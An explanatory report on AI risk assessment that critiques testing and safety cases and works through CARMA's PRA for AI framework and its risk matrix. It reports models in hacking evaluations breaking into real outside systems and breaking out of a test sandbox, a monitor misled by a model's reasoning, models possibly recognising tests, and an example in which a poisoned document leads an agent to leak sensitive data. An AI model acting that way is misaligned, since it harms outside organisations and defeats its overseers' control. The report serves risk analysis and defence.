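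Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the six methods on which most AI risk assessment relies, three of which are kinds of test. They object that many safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, mainly measure general ability, so a more capable model scores better whether or not it is safer. Models also outgrow benchmarks within months. Model evaluations test for a particular harmful ability, sometimes by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. They can be more thorough than a benchmark, but they cover only the scenarios the testers chose beforehand. In red teaming, testers attack a model to provoke harmful behaviour. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but an attack may also fail only because the tester lacked skill or time.

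All three kinds of test give a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the developer knows the model needs safeguards. But it is a mistake to treat a low score as evidence of safety, because the model may be able to do more than it did in the test.

Developers use scaling policies, such as Anthropic's, to make decisions based on test results. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that these policies sort complicated risks into a few coarse categories, concentrate on misuse and a few technical abilities, and do little to anticipate sudden jumps in capability. They also object that companies treat further scaling as the default and mostly judge their own compliance. The objection about compliance is less true of Anthropic than it was in 2025, since METR has now published several reviews of its risk reports.

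A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Assessors can make the argument easier by defining that use narrowly, which can leave out dangers just outside it. One false claim can also invalidate the whole case. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, meaning they could evade the company's oversight. This dependence is a weakness, but Anthropic states it explicitly, so critics know which claim to challenge.

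Auditors face a trade-off between access and independence, because a company's own auditors can see everything but work for the company, while outsiders are freer to criticise but see less. METR faced this trade-off in its work on the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the review of automated research, METR received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

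According to Wisakanto and colleagues, people who use these methods also tend to believe that harms are uncommon, easy to see and possible to fix afterwards. Such a belief is an undocumented assumption when a risk conclusion depends on it and the assessors neither state nor justify it. Wisakanto and colleagues are promoting a competing framework. They support their criticism mostly with argument and citations, and do not measure how often the methods miss a danger. Some companies have begun to document more. Anthropic's August report, for example, has a section on limitations, which includes the possibility that its models' abilities change suddenly with scale. But the institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

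### What 300 clean tests allow

Even a perfect test record permits more failures than most people would expect. Suppose a tester gives a model 300 independent harmful requests and it refuses all of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the tester finds the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

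(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At a rate of 1%, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the model would have a 97% chance of passing all 300 tests, but would still fail about 100 times in a million requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million requests without a failure.

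The tests must also be independent. If the tester wrote ten requests and reworded each one 30 times, and the model treats every version of a request alike, there are only ten independent tests. The upper limit then rises from 1% to 26%.

The limit also does not apply to conditions the tester left out. Suppose all 300 test requests were in English, but 1% of the requests the model will receive are in other languages. Out of a million requests, 10,000 would then be in languages the tester never tried, and failure on every one of them would be consistent with the test results. Another 100,000 tests in English would tighten the limit only for the 990,000 English requests. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for conditions in which a safeguard fails and then use them repeatedly.

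### One result, two priors

A test result also leads people with different priors to different conclusions. Take an invented test for whether a model would sabotage its developer's work. The test flags 80% of models that would do so, and wrongly flags 10% of models that would not. A new model passes. Before the test, one assessor thought there was a 1% chance that the model would commit sabotage, and another thought there was a 30% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is:

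P(would sabotage | pass) = (prior × 0.2) / (prior × 0.2 + (1 − prior) × 0.9)

| Prior | Calculation | Probability after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 / 0.893 | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.06 / 0.69 | 8.7% |

Both assessors can truthfully write that the model passed and that the result reassured them, but the second still thinks sabotage is almost 40 times as likely as the first does and might well refuse to release the model. If they record only the pass, readers cannot tell which assessor's conclusion the company acted on. Recording the prior and the test's error rates as well would let readers quickly recalculate the probability with a different prior.

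More tests would bring the two assessors' estimates closer together. The second assessor would need four passes on independent tests of this quality to get below the 0.2% that the first reached after one. But if a model can recognise a test, it is less safe to assume that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in deployment. If dangerous models behave well under test so often that only 10% of them are flagged, a pass should not change either assessor's estimate. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

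### An assumption about the test setting fails

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests of Claude models' hacking skills had given the models internet access by mistake. An outside partner had built the exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, as is normal for such tests. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three. Nine days before Anthropic published it, OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

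Switching the safeguards off was reasonable only if the exercises were in fact isolated. An analyst drawing an event tree would have had to ask how likely the isolation was to fail and what would stop the model if it did. With the safeguards off, little remained to stop the model except its own restraint. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner's environments had been sealed as intended, and it later found that its newer cyber safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents.

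Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) records further failed assumptions. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which models also had internet access, and so missed the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted clear evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

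The same problem affected one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a second AI model to look for dangerous actions. When Anthropic ran this monitor on the most serious incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about half when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript. The monitor was supposed to be an independent check, but the reasoning of the model it was checking could mislead it.

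Testing before release had given no warning. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Repeating the usual tests a few hundred times would probably not have helped. The first three incidents occurred in six test runs, or about one run for every 23,500 transcripts in the first search. At that rate, 300 runs would have had a 99% chance of producing no incidents. This estimate is rough because the models and exercises differed and four of the six runs were of the same exercise.

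Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that recreates these conditions. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These percentages measure how often the models acted harmfully once an unusual situation had arisen, in a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. They are not estimates of risk, and Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise in ordinary use. It therefore has an estimate for a later branch of an event tree, but no frequency for the starting event.

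Safeguards can also be absent without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months its bioweapon filters had not been running on exchanges with contractors. An assessor who assumed the filters covered all use of the models would have underestimated the risk during that time, however well the filters performed in tests.

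### Why developers measure capabilities

Developers have good reasons to concentrate on capabilities. They can test whether a model completes a difficult task and repeat the test when the model changes. To estimate harm, they would also have to guess how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled those people are, and how well the rest of society would defend itself. Cohere, for example, left radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considered studies of their likelihood immature and often lacking a clear theory of how harm would occur. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and Lewis's group had urged similar restraint about reactors.

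This is a strong argument against giving a precise probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker reason to leave harm out of the written assessment, partly because capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A verdict based on a survey of 16 employees also depends on judgement, and a developer could ask specialists about attackers in much the same way.

Capability thresholds also depend on guesses about attackers. Anthropic has one biological weapons threshold for helping people with basic technical training and another for helping well-funded teams with recent PhDs. To choose these groups, the company had to form a view of who might attack and what holds them back. It has not published an estimate of how many such people there are or how likely they are to try, and without one, nobody can work out how much harm a model just below the threshold might do.

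## The PRA for AI framework: finding the hazards

A developer who tests an AI system for a few chosen dangers cannot tell from the results which dangers were left out. The PRA for AI framework is meant to address this by having users look for hazards in each part of the system and each part of the world the system could damage. Wisakanto and colleagues developed it at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a project of a US charity. CARMA released the first version in October 2024 as a spreadsheet, which it calls the workbook, and a paper explaining the method in April 2025.

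Wisakanto, Casheekar and Mallah objected in an early draft, *Introducing Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, that existing methods often measure "remote proxies to safety" and miss effects on society as a whole. The PRA for AI website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, lists a wide range of harms that the method should cover, including misuse, loss of control, side effects and gradual damage to institutions.

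Wisakanto and colleagues say that assessors can rarely cover many threats and study each one in depth. They chose to cover many threats roughly, because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the harm is spread across pathways. If ten pathways contribute equally, an assessor who measures three exactly and ignores the rest finds 30% of the harm. That may be closer to the truth than a rough estimate of all ten, which could be wrong by a factor of ten. But if one pathway accounts for 90% of the harm, as one sequence did in the earlier chemical plant example, an assessor who picks three pathways at random has a 70% chance of missing it, so a rough estimate of all ten is better.

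### Four categories and 61 aspects

CARMA's taxonomy of places to look for hazards has four categories, including capabilities, domain knowledge, and impact domains. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reason or use software tools. Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for example in biology or computer security. Impact domains are the areas of life where harm occurs.

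The remaining category is affordances, the features of a system's set-up or surroundings that let it act on the world. Two copies of the same model have the same capabilities and knowledge, but their affordances differ if one can only answer questions and the other can send email from a company account.

Each category divides into groups, and each group into aspects. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists 61 aspects in ten groups:

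| Category | Groups | Aspects | Examples of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 5 | 32 | Inductive reasoning, autonomy, multilinguality |
| Domain knowledge | 1 | 5 | Software and AI engineering, life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances | 1 | 6 | Tool accessibility, access control, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | 3 | 18 | Individuals' privacy and security, societal infrastructure and institutions, biodiversity |

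The aspects divide into clusters of hazards, and the clusters into single hazards, which makes five levels in all. For example, a critical failure of the power grid caused by AI is a single hazard under societal infrastructure and institutions.

CARMA's researchers derived the upper three levels by asking what an AI system needs in order to perceive its environment, process information and act. They left the details to a separate paper, listed as forthcoming in 2025. The entries at the two lower levels are only illustrations, and assessors must add hazards that suit the system they are studying. One suggested source is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. An assessor who finds phishing there might add a hazard under knowledge of psychology, such as deceptive messages that an AI system tailors to one victim. In February 2026 the public taxonomy still showed only the upper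 three levels, so assessors must name most of the actual hazards themselves.

### Three ways to search

In bottleneck analysis, assessors take one aspect of the system at a time, imagine it at the highest level it could plausibly reach, and hold everything else fixed. They then ask what new harms become possible, and at what level. For example, the taxonomy includes "integrative cognitive orchestration", roughly the ability to combine several kinds of reasoning. An assessor would ask how good the system must be at this before it could deceive people strategically or manipulate them in sophisticated ways. The answer identifies an ability worth measuring and the point at which a small improvement could matter a great deal.

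Assessors can also apply the technique to an impact domain. They hold the AI system fixed and suppose, for instance, that the public becomes worse at telling reliable information from false information. A model that could not mislead many people before might then do so without any new ability. Retesting the model would not detect this change, because the model itself has not changed.

Some harms require two changes at once, and bottleneck analysis can miss them. Suppose an AND gate joins two conditions for an attack, expert hacking skill and access to a company's internal network, and the system meets neither. The attack remains impossible if the assessor raises only the skill or grants only the access.

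Aspect interaction analysis can catch such cases. Assessors take pairs of aspects and ask whether together they would create a new harm, or amplify or transform an existing one. Larger combinations matter too. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system, which could plan sophisticated attacks that would be impossible if any of the three were missing.

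Searching every combination of aspects quickly becomes impractical. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 triples, and assessing the pairs alone would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each. CARMA's recommended protocol for a standard assessment mainly uses the ten groups, which form only 45 pairs. For combinations of three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known or imagined threats, so assessors will tend to find combinations that somebody has already thought of.

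Competence-incompetence analysis distinguishes harm a system causes by succeeding at a harmful task from harm it causes by failing at a useful one. In one example from CARMA's workbook, a competent system combines knowledge from several fields to invent a scam, which thieves use to steal about $20 million. In another, an incompetent system misunderstands cause and effect and makes disastrous decisions while managing a nuclear power plant. Accuracy tests can catch many errors of judgement, but the system that invented the scam could pass them all because a successful scam is not an error. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards from competence to cause the larger harms.

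Under the framework, assessors should also look for combinations of strengths and weaknesses. A system that plans well but is poor at foreseeing side effects may carry out a dangerous plan efficiently. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, Claude models combined skill with poor judgement. An assessor who rated the two separately could have missed the danger of the combination.

### From a poisoned document to a data breach

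Once assessors have found a hazard, they trace how it could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide this risk pathway into six elements. They illustrate the elements with an AI agent that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers. An attacker plants a poisoned document for the agent to find.

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
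|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The capability, knowledge or affordance where the pathway starts | The system can take in outside documents |
| Source aspect-adjacent hazard | The first point at which that aspect could lead to harm | An attacker could supply a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | A later state on the way to harm | The system adds the document to its knowledge base |
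| Propagation operator | The mechanism that carries the risk onward or changes it | During a routine query, the agent retrieves the corrupted information, which prompts it to do something unintended |
| Terminal aspect-adjacent hazard | The last vulnerability before the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | The impact domain where the harm occurs | Individuals' privacy and security |

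The harm is the breach of confidentiality. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see where a safeguard could break the chain. The system's owner could check documents before the system accepts them, train the agent to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or block it from sending data outside the organisation. Blocking outgoing data would also help against attackers who get their instructions to the agent another way.

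Assessors can build a pathway in either direction. In forward chaining, they start from a source aspect and follow events towards harm, as in an event tree. In backward chaining, they start from the harm and look for what could have caused it, as in a fault tree. An assessor who starts from document intake finds the poisoned document and then the breach. One who starts from the breach may also find causes unrelated to document intake, such as an employee who gives the agent access to files it does not need.

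Rasmussen's team could work backward from a single event, a core melt. AI assessors have no such event, but CARMA gives them 18 impact domains as starting points. Although these domains are much vaguer than a core melt, a reviewer can at least check whether the assessors used them all.

Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 propagation operators. Three of them show why a system that looks safe in tests can still do harm on a large scale:

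- Accumulation means that small harms add up to a large one over time.
- Correlation means that harm comes from many users or copies of a system making similar decisions, which tests of single decisions do not reveal.
- Entrainment means that use of a system creates pressure to keep using it, through habit, addiction or the expectations of other people.

The framework's main example is a medical system with a bias in its diagnoses. If two hospitals use the same system, a second opinion may only repeat the first mistake, much as one shared cause could disable both reactor pumps. Entrainment makes the problem harder to correct, because doctors who rely on the system may be out of practice at working without it.

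The list of operators mixes mechanisms (correlation), causes ("malfunction") and types of result ("economic effect"). Wisakanto and colleagues also use their terms inconsistently. Their medical example uses "accrual" for small harms adding up, but their table calls this accumulation and reserves accrual for unlikely events that become probable over a longer period. These problems matter little if assessors use the list only to prompt ideas, but they would matter more if two teams tried to compare their pathways.

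### How complete can the search be?

Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessment methods and rate PRA high for coverage of threats to society, safety benchmarks medium, and model evaluations low. They are rating their own approach, though they also give it the lowest rating for enforcing objectivity.

With a taxonomy, a reviewer can see when assessors have entered nothing under a category such as biodiversity or access control, and can ask why. But a single minor hazard is enough to fill a category such as life sciences, so a table with no blanks may still lack the hazards that matter most.

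One way to test a taxonomy's coverage is to compare it with a list of known risks. *The AI risk repository* (2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and places 1,506 of them (87%) in the 24 subdomains of its own taxonomy. Even 100% coverage would show only that a taxonomy has categories for the risks already published. It would also be easy to achieve with categories as broad as CARMA's "Collective Psychology & Epistemics", which could include almost any harm to public debate.

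Another approach is to compare two teams' lists. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 60. The two teams together found 50, so about ten are still missing. This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently. If both use the same taxonomy and examples, they will tend to find the same hazards and overlook the same ones, and the estimate of what they missed will be too low. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the predefined categories and fail to consider more unusual risks.

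The choice of categories also affects what assessors find. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) sorts hazards partly by the stage of a system's life at which they arise, so its users would ask what could go wrong at each stage of development. CARMA's taxonomy isn't divided this way. The repository has a subdomain for the welfare of AI systems, but CARMA's impact domains cover only individuals, society and the biosphere, so harm to an AI system has no obvious place in them. None of the 61 aspects describes the people who might misuse a system, and misuse appears only among the propagation operators. Assessors who gave each aspect equal time would spend more than half their effort on capabilities and about 8% on domain knowledge, which includes everything the system knows about biology, chemistry and weapons.

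In practice, assessors will not give every aspect equal time. Wisakanto and colleagues tell them to concentrate on the pathways that seem most severe, guided by published work and prominent threat models. This is sensible when time is short, but it brings back the preference for well-known dangers that CARMA set out to correct. Assessors must also decide when they have searched an aspect thoroughly enough and record their reasons, but there is no fixed standard for making that decision.

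The number of scenarios is a problem. CARMA's taxonomy has 43 source aspects and 18 impact domains, which gives 774 possible pairs of start and end points before anyone has filled in the steps between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of CARMA's approach as a "systematic, but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, sort scenarios by attacker, target and method of attack, and model only the combinations they consider most relevant, which leaves few enough to estimate each step in detail. However, they do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, which CARMA's assessors can include.

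Neither approach solves the problem of coverage. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues, who included researchers from both CARMA and SaferAI, reported on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, where good catalogues of attacks exist. They warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, which, like a low test score, cannot show that a system is safe.

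Wisakanto and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2025. They wrote that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, described their method as a way of sampling hazards, and said it cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns. They let their categories overlap on purpose, so that an assessor who misses a hazard in one place may find it in another. Organisations with little time can choose a shallower protocol. They still claim that a structured search finds important hazards that a search without a taxonomy would miss.

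That claim is plausible, and CARMA could test it by having two groups of assessors, one with the taxonomy and one without, examine the same AI system and comparing the hazards they find. So far the published support comes from experts who reviewed the framework. They liked its use of both forward and backward chaining, and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. In August 2025, PRA for AI still listed a detailed case study of a foundation model as a planned addition to the workbook.

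## The PRA for AI framework: from scenarios to risk levels

Once assessors have traced a pathway from a hazard to a harm, they judge how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In the PRA for AI workbook, they choose a band for each and use a fixed table to convert the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact probability for an event that has never happened would imply knowledge nobody has. Bands also save time because their width serves as the error range, which assessors would otherwise have to work out for every estimate.

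### Severity and likelihood

The workbook has six severity levels. Assessors can assign a harm to a level by deaths, financial losses or lost jobs, or by matching it to descriptions of geopolitical, environmental and social damage.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | One of CARMA's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
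| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The boundaries for deaths come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first three boundaries, before CARMA rounds them, are 21, 21 × 34 = 714, and 714 × 55 = 39,270. The bands therefore widen as the harm gets worse, from a factor of 20 at level 1 to more than 140 at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues say this growth reflects the way harm from AI can cascade through society, but they also chose the starting number to give practical scales, so the formula is not evidence about how large AI harms are likely to be.

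The table also equates different kinds of harm. In most of the table, one death counts the same as $10 million in damage or 300 people out of work for a year or more. These are value judgements, and an assessor who rejects them will often disagree with the severity level the table gives to a scenario in which AI mainly destroys jobs.

Likelihood runs from level 8, for odds better than 1 in 10, down to level 1, for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Each level is ten times less likely than the one above it. Level 0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion, such as somebody building a perpetual motion machine. Assessors fix the period that all the odds cover at the start, for example one year or five years.

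Unlike the verbal ratings in developers' risk reports, these levels have fixed meanings. Likelihood level 5, for example, always means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so readers who disagree with an assessor's choice of level still know what it means.

### Scoring one scenario

Assessors estimate the probability of each step in a scenario, given that the earlier steps have happened, and then combine them. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified formula for misuse:

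P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Take an invented scenario in which attackers use a model to kill at least 40,000 people within a year. The assessors think there is a 50% chance that the model has the necessary ability, a 2% chance that somebody misuses it if so, and a 5% chance that the misuse does that much harm:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

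This is likelihood level 5, and 40,000 deaths is severity level 4. The workbook looks up the pair in the risk table:

| Likelihood level | Lowest odds in the band | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
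| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scenario gets risk level 5. Changing one assumption at a time shows how firm that result is:

| Assumption changed | Odds | Likelihood level | Risk level |
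|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the ability exists, from 50% to 90% | About 1 in 1,100 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of misuse, from 2% to 5% | 1 in 800 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of harm after misuse, from 5% to 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Assessment period, from one year to five | About 1 in 400 | 6 | 6 |
| Deaths, from 40,000 to 4 million | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 6 |

The risk can nearly double without changing the level, but a slightly larger increase changes it. The level also depends on the assessment period, so two teams that agree completely about a model could publish different levels because one looked a year ahead and the other five.

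Some assumptions do not appear in the formula. Suppose the 2% and the 5% describe one group of attackers, and 100 such groups could each try independently. If the model has the necessary ability, the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 9.5%. The overall chance is about 1 in 21, which gives likelihood level 7 and risk level 7. The 50% enters the calculation only once because every group depends on the same model.

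Test results can support estimates for individual steps. If red teamers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can cite that figure for the step in which an attacker evades the model's safeguards, after judging how closely the test resembled the scenario. They can also lower an estimate when tests suggest that the model lacks a necessary ability, but this needs more care because a low test score gives only a lower bound on ability.

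Splitting a scenario into steps seems to help people estimate, but the evidence is old. The LessWrong article *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 that favour finer estimates over a single overall one, but leaves open whether the benefit remains when analysts combine the finer estimates in a larger model. Small errors in the same direction also multiply. If an assessor sets the probability of each of ten steps a fifth too low, the product is about a ninth of what it should be, an error of nearly one likelihood level.

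### The log and the report card

For each scenario, assessors log where the pathway starts, its main steps, their assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, and any biases that might have affected their judgement. They must also record how sensitive the result is to the critical assumptions. For the invented scenario, they should note that the risk level rises to 6 if the chance of misuse is 5%, because the score alone doesn't show this.

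Another part of the log describes the system, including its exact version, how much access the assessors had, and what they assumed about its safeguards and surroundings. One of CARMA's sample entries is that the system has no direct internet access. Anthropic wrongly made the same assumption about its hacking exercises. An assessor who has to justify an assumption and say what happens if it fails has a reason to check it.

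When the assessors finish, the workbook produces a report card with the highest risk level in each of the ten aspect groups and overall. In the fuller protocols, separate columns show risks from interactions between aspects and from the spread of harm through society. Assessors can also sort the scenarios under six kinds of societal breakdown, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and compare them on a radar chart. The workbook counts the scenarios in each cell of the risk table and saves a dated copy of the log. PRA for AI says readers should always review the report card together with these counts and the log.

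### Why the highest justified estimate stands

Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend that a team do the assessment. Each member first estimates alone. When the estimates differ widely, the members compare their assumptions and may revise their estimates, in a procedure adapted from the Delphi method. They do not have to agree. The team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion, because CARMA wants to avoid underestimating risks. The Australian government's AI assessment tool has a similar rule in its section *3. Inherent risk assessment*, which says that assessors who are uncertain or disagree should choose the higher rating.

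The discussion is meant to correct mistakes before the team applies the rule. Suppose one assessor chooses likelihood level 5 and another chooses 7, and they find that the second was considering the next five years when the assessment covers only one. The second assessor might lower their level to 6, and if the reasons for that level are sound, the team records it.

Even so, the rule pushes estimates upward, and more so in larger teams. For example, if assessors independently pick the right likelihood level half the time, one level too high a quarter of the time, and one level too low a quarter of the time, the highest of five estimates will be too high 76% of the time. Discussion should reduce this bias, though Wisakanto and colleagues do not report by how much.

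A bias towards caution is reasonable for a first screening, since a false alarm leads to some extra analysis and a missed danger could be far worse. The bias is less suitable for comparing two systems that different teams assessed. The log lists the team's members, so a reader can at least see that five people assessed one system and two assessed the other. Publishing everyone's final estimate next to the highest would be better.

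### Does a higher level mean more harm?

A scenario can have a lower risk level than another but nearly eight times the expected harm. Likelihood level 7 with severity level 3 gives risk level 6. Near the top of both bands, that is almost a 1 in 10 chance of almost 40,000 deaths, or nearly 4,000 expected deaths. Likelihood level 3 with severity level 6 gives risk level 7, but at the bottom of both bands, that is a 1 in a million chance of 500 million deaths, or 500 expected deaths.

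Giving extra weight to extreme losses could justify this ranking, but not the ranking of some other pairs. A 1 in 1,100 chance of 450 million deaths gets risk level 6, while a 1 in 9 chance of 3.5 million deaths gets level 9, even though the first has slightly more expected deaths (about 409,000 against 389,000) and would be far worse if it happened. This happens because severity level 5 is wide enough to include both death tolls.

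Working through every cell gives the following ranges, with the world's population of about 8 billion as the upper limit for severity level 6:

| Risk level | Fewest expected deaths | Most expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 350,000 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 4,000 | 80 million |
| 7 | 70 | 5 million |
| 6 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 350 |

Within each of these levels, the highest number of expected deaths is at least 20,000 times the lowest, and neighbouring levels overlap heavily. A reader can be sure that the higher-rated of two scenarios has more expected deaths only when they are at least four levels apart. The table is still a rough guide, because most pairs with the same or similar ratings will differ by less than these extremes.

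This kind of table is called a risk matrix, and its problems are well known. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that risk matrices are common in high-reliability industries. Cox also noted that they were widely used, but he found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

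Cox's most serious result is that a risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than chance when their frequency falls as their severity rises. In one example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides both at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. Every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated "low", and its expected harm is 0.14. A hazard with probability 0.65 and severity 0.1 is rated "medium", although its expected harm is only 0.065. Whenever this matrix gives two such hazards different ratings, the one with lower expected harm gets the higher rating.

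AI risks may well follow this pattern, because minor harms are common and catastrophes are rare or have not happened. CARMA's table has many more cells than Cox's example and does not fail so completely. An assessor can avoid the problem altogether by multiplying the probability and death toll logged for each scenario. This requires a single best estimate of severity for each scenario, which the levels were supposed to make unnecessary, but even a rough estimate would often show which of two risks is larger.

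### Forty moderate risks and one larger one

The report card shows only the highest level in each aspect group, so a system with one moderate risk looks the same as a system with many. Suppose system A has 40 independent scenarios in one group, each with a 1 in 200 chance of killing 5,000 people, and each gets risk level 5. System B has a single scenario with a 1 in 50 chance of killing 5,000 people, which gets level 6.

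| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Level on the report card | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 18% | 2% |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 100 |

System A looks safer on the card, but its expected harm is ten times as large. A reader might realise this after checking the scenario count and seeing 40 entries in one cell.

Wisakanto and colleagues take the maximum so that lower risks do not dilute the most serious ones. This is a sound argument against averaging, since an average would make system B look almost harmless if it also had 39 trivial scenarios. But it doesn't rule out summing the risks, because an extra scenario can only increase a sum.

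Addition, though, can count the same danger twice, because CARMA's categories overlap and assessors may record it in two of them. Taking the maximum avoids double counting, but the result depends on how finely assessors divide a scenario. If they split system B's scenario into ten variants, each with a 1 in 500 chance, every variant gets level 5 and the card drops from 6 to 5, even though the system hasn't changed. The sum would stay the same. An assessor who wanted a lower score could exploit this, which is one reason Wisakanto and colleagues are right to call the honesty and independence of assessors crucial.

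The highest overall level may also be uninformative for advanced systems. Any scenario with severity level 6 gets at least risk level 6 unless its probability is below 1 in 100 million. Few careful assessors could be that confident that a very capable model will not contribute to a global catastrophe. Most such models would then score between 6 and 9 because of one speculative scenario, whatever their other risks. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single number for a whole system loses critical information, and the levels for separate groups are more useful.

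### Errors in the reference examples

Few people have a feel for odds of 1 in 50,000. CARMA therefore gives familiar events as reference points for each likelihood level, so that an assessor can ask whether a scenario is more or less likely than, say, a certain poker hand. Several of the examples in the framework's paper are in the wrong place:

| Event | Level in the paper | Actual odds | Correct level |
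|---|---|---|---|
| Seven heads in a row | 7 | 1 in 128 | 6 |
| Double six three times in a row | 6 | 1 in 46,656 | 4 |
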